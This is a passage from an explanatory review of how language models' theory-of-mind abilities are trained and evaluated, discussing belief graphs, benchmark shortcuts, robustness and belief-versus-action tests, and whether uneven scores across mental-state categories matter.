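A more elaborate approach takes the record of beliefs out of the model's text and puts it into a separate statistical model. Chen, Cova and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning*, designed theirs for people deciding whether to flee a wildfire, who hold several related beliefs at once, such as "my home is in danger" and "I might be injured". Each belief is a variable $b_i$ that is either true or false of the person. A language model reads what the person has just observed, and its internal representations determine how strongly the evidence supports each belief ($\phi_i$) and how strongly each pair of beliefs go together ($\phi_{ij}$). The probability of any combination of beliefs is then

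$$P(b_1,\dots,b_K) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \phi_i(b_i) + \sum_{i<j}\phi_{ij}(b_i,b_j)\Big)$$

Suppose there are two beliefs and no evidence about either. Each of the four combinations has a probability of 25%. Adding a link of strength 1 that applies when both are true raises that combination to 48% and lowers the other three to 17% each, so the probability of each belief on its own rises from 50% to 65%. The calculation starts from these values at the next time step, so beliefs can build up as new information arrives. A final component predicts the person's action from the whole set of beliefs.

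The system's training data includes what people observed and did, but not what they believed, and training favours beliefs that explain the actions. With Qwen3-8B as the language model, the system predicted 92% of final evacuation decisions and 84% of the steps before them, compared with 69% and 28% for Qwen3-8B on its own. For most of the six beliefs, its estimates also correlated better than those of the rival methods with what residents later reported in surveys.

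Chen, Cova and colleagues report belief and action accuracy on three theory-of-mind benchmarks, but no scores for desire, emotion or intention, so their results provide no evidence about balance across the usual categories. Their SimpleToM results, discussed below, do show that belief scores and the use of beliefs don't always improve together.

### Training on belief questions

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, tried two ways of training Qwen2.5 models with between half a billion and 7 billion parameters. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce correct answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes several answers to each question, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The training set had 3,200 questions, most of them produced by the program behind Hi-ToM and the rest taken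 from ExploreToM, a benchmark that uses a search program to create hard stories. The reward depended on the layout of the response and whether the final answer was right, so a response could earn it even if its reasoning was nonsense.

The smaller models' gains came largely without written reasoning. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on Hi-ToM rose from 40.7% to 79.2% with training, while its responses became 88% shorter and often did little more than repeat the answer. Supervised fine-tuning with no written reasoning raised the same model's score to 80.5%. The smallest model's score on fourth-order questions rose from 23.8% to 85.8%, although it had trained only on questions up to the third order.

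The 7-billion-parameter model seems to have learned more than the 3-billion-parameter one. Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the larger model's written reasoning, with the concluding sentence removed, and its accuracy on fourth-order questions rose from 30.5% to 77.3%. The smaller model's reasoning raised it only to 55.8%. The two trained models had nearly the same Hi-ToM scores (84.5% and 81.2%), so a reader couldn't detect this difference from the benchmark score alone.

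Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, explain how such small models could do so well. They asked a language model to propose simple rules for answering each of eight benchmarks, turned the rules into programs, and flagged any rule that beat guessing by at least 20 points. They also checked whether surface features such as option length predicted the right answer. Four of the eight benchmarks had serious shortcuts: ExploreToM, FANToM, ToMi and Hi-ToM. On Hi-ToM, the rule is to name the place where the object was when the first person mentioned in the question left the room. It answers about 95% of all questions correctly, and 99% of those at the third and fourth orders. A model with half a billion parameters could plausibly learn this rule.

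Zhong and colleagues found that questions that require tracking who saw what, which include most belief questions, are especially prone to shortcuts, much more so than questions about intentions. Training on flawed data could therefore raise belief scores in particular. If belief is a model's weakest category, the result would be a narrower profile like the one in the last row of the invented table.

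Training a model on one test can lower its scores on others. When Zhong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on ExploreToM, its score on that test rose from 62% to about 95%, but its score on Hi-ToM fell from 43.6% to about 35%. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, supervised fine-tuning also cut scores on a set of school mathematics problems almost to zero, a loss that a profile of mental-state categories wouldn't show. Reinforcement learning left the mathematics scores intact.

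Zhong and colleagues then repeated the training on benchmarks that had passed their checks. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B across the seven question types in OpenToM:

| | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 46.4% | 7.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 83.1% | 12.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, answers only | 78.7% | 19.1 |
| Reinforcement learning with written reasoning | 89.1% | 7.0 |

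The best training method also has the narrowest spread, which fits the view that balance shows better reasoning. But the untrained model has nearly the same spread and answers correctly about half as often. The answers-only version is the most uneven because it scored 36% on attitudes, no better than before training, but improved greatly in every other category.

On ToMATO, reinforcement learning with reasoning beat supervised fine-tuning by 3.6 points on intention, 3.3 on desire, 2.8 on knowledge and 1.3 on belief, and trailed it by 1.2 on emotion. Its lead on belief, the category that most of these methods target, was the smallest of the four. These differences don't show whether accuracy became more even across the categories, because that depends on where each category started.

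Training can also target the connection between steps. In *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva et al., 2026), models wrote one if–then rule before each answer, such as "if Noor believes the pitcher holds oat milk, she will use it for the latte." Averaged over four benchmarks and five model sizes, reinforcement learning with rules reached 74.2%, compared with 67.0% for free-form reasoning. The paper reports results by benchmark, not by mental-state category.

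The rules vary in quality because the reward doesn't depend on them. In one story, Noah sees a sweater in a bucket and leaves before someone moves the sweater. The smallest model wrote the rule "If Noah enters the patio, he will enter the bucket," but still answered correctly that he would look in the bucket. Oh and colleagues found that adding the smallest models' rules to GPT-4o mini's prompt lowered its accuracy, while adding larger models' rules mostly raised it.

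### Tests that would justify the credit

If a method improves how a model reasons about beliefs, its designers should be able to predict which tasks will improve. Better tracking of who saw what should help with questions about true and false beliefs, nested questions about wishes and feelings, and predictions of what people will do, but not with estimating how many envelopes "some" refers to. Gains that match these predictions would be much better evidence of improved reasoning than a lower standard deviation, and they would often be uneven across categories.

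**New kinds of task.** A model that has only learned a benchmark's format should gain little on a different benchmark. Zhong and colleagues trained on OpenToM and tested on ToMATO, which uses conversations instead of stories. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the ToMATO score from 67.5% to 56.8%, while reinforcement learning with reasoning raised it to 70.4%. That gain of about three points is modest next to the 43 points the same training added on OpenToM. When they trained only on OpenToM's first-order questions, accuracy on its second-order questions rose from 45.7% to 74.3% with reinforcement learning and to 65.3% with supervised fine-tuning. Researchers disagree about how far such gains transfer, and *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion to Zhong and colleagues.

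**Altered stories.** Zhong and colleagues also tested their trained models on stories with small changes that reverse the answer, such as "like" turned into "dislike". On OpenToM, accuracy fell by 17 points after supervised fine-tuning and by 8 after reinforcement learning. They also report how many of the stories that a model got right in the original must also have been right in the altered version. With accuracy $a$ on the originals and $b$ on the altered stories, that share is at least

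$$\frac{a+b-1}{a}$$

or zero if the result is negative. It comes to 59% for supervised fine-tuning and 79% for reinforcement learning. Both are minimums, and the true shares could be higher. This is more useful than two separate averages, because a model could score 70% on each version while getting different stories right.

A model can also be scored on whether it answers every question about a story correctly. Someone who understands the shed-key story can say where the key is, where Ann thinks it is and where Bob thinks it is. A model that always names the key's real location gets two of these three right, so it averages 67%, but it never gets all three. Scoring whole stories therefore exposes rules that score fairly well on individual questions. ToMBench includes a story-level coherence test for this reason, and its moved-object stories, with six questions each, suit the test well.

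A story score should be compared with the score that random mistakes would produce. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly and its mistakes fall at random, it will get all six right in $0.9^6$, or 53%, of stories. If the same model had a story score of 75%, its mistakes would be clustered in certain stories. We would expect this from a model that usually forms a complete picture of who knows what but sometimes fails to, though it could also happen because a few stories are badly written.

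**From belief to action.** A belief is useful mainly because it helps to predict what someone will do. SimpleToM, a benchmark by Yuling Gu and colleagues, asks about both, and they found that models often identify a character's mental state correctly but then fail to predict or judge the character's actions. Chen, Cova and colleagues give figures for five models, alone and with their belief graph:

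| SimpleToM | Alone: belief | Alone: action | With graph: belief | With graph: action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 68.9% | 50.5% | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.3% | 51.8% | 96.1% | 99.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.0% | 73.2% | 91.7% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.7% | 76.7% | 94.8% | 99.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 96.8% | 75.6% | 85.7% | 93.3% |

Without the graph, every model did much worse on action questions than on belief questions. Llama-3-70B had the best belief score of the five, yet it got a quarter of the action questions wrong. With the graph, its belief score fell by 11 points and its action score rose by 18, so the belief score alone would suggest that the method made the model worse. The near-perfect action scores should be discounted somewhat, because the graph learns from examples of actions and the models without it were given none. On BigToM, another benchmark with both kinds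 of question, Llama-3-70B predicted actions about equally well with and without the graph (87% and 88%).

The gap between belief and action questions is largest when the character's belief is false. Jeon and Lee scored BigToM's true-belief and false-belief questions separately. With a plain prompt, GPT-3.5 correctly identified 69% of the false beliefs but only 13% of the resulting actions, where guessing between the two options would have given 50%. It predicted 96% of actions correctly when the belief was true, so it was evidently predicting what someone who knew the facts would do. GPT-4o identified 98% of the false beliefs and 80% of the resulting actions. PICTURE raised GPT-3.5's score on these actions to 82% and GPT-4o's to 94%, which is better evidence for the method than its effect on belief questions.

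John Muchovej and colleagues applied a more demanding version of this idea in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026). They tested whether GPT-4o has a single consistent model of how mental states cause behaviour, whether or not it resembles the human one. GPT-4o came close to people's judgements on a simple task but failed a logically equivalent one, and the actions it predicted from mental states fitted poorly with the mental states it inferred from actions. A model could score high in both categories and still be inconsistent in these ways, because each score comes from its own set of questions.

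*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) reverses the usual test by asking a model to produce a belief rather than identify one. For example, the model may have to make Ann believe the key is in the tin when it is really in the drawer. It can move objects and send people in and out of rooms, but it can't persuade anyone by talking. It therefore has to let Ann see the key in the tin, send her away, and then move the key to the drawer. The model has no list of options to choose from and no familiar question to recognise.

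GPT-5 achieved about 80% of 600 such goals and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants, though its success varied more with the setting, such as a hotel or a military base. False beliefs were harder to produce than true ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about a sixth as high for false beliefs, which would lower a 90% success rate to about 60%. Slater and colleagues also turned each goal into a finished story with questions, and counted the story as passed only if the model answered every question correctly. Most of the stronger models did much better at answering than at acting, but GPT-5 did about equally well at both. On this evidence, an older model's score on belief questions overstates what it can do with beliefs, but the gap between answering and acting has closed for at least one newer model.

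### Does an uneven profile matter?

It is reasonable to care about balance. The categories depend on one another, since people act on beliefs and desires together. If a model uses a general understanding of people, a much lower score in one category is surprising and worth investigating. A model that has practised on one kind of story will often score conspicuously higher on that kind, and GPT-4's scores on ToMBench's templated stories seem to fit this pattern. Similarly high scores in every category, on several benchmarks with different formats, would be hard to achieve with a handful of shortcuts.

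The opposing view is that an uneven profile does no harm if each score is good enough for its purpose. For example, an assistant that tracks which colleagues have heard about a change of plan needs to be right about who knows what, but it can be bad at sarcasm. People also score unevenly, as the graduate students did on ToMBench, and we still credit them with understanding minds.

Even when a task combines categories, overall accuracy matters much more than evenness, unless the weak category is very weak or the task depends mainly on it. The weakest category limits the whole less than it might seem. Suppose a prediction is right only if the model gets both a belief and a desire right, and that mistakes on the two are independent. With 75% accuracy on each, the model succeeds 56% of the time. With 90% on one and 60% on the other, it succeeds 54% of the time. Closing the 30-point gap without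 changing the average therefore gains two points, while raising both scores from 75% to 80% gains eight.

The second view seems right about practical use, but it relies on a category score meaning the same thing in the benchmark as in the application. GPT-4o answered 66% of desire questions correctly on ToMBench and 86% on ToMATO. Someone who needs 80% accuracy on desire questions can't tell from either score whether GPT-4o is good enough. They would do better to write a few hundred questions like those the application will handle and test the model on them.
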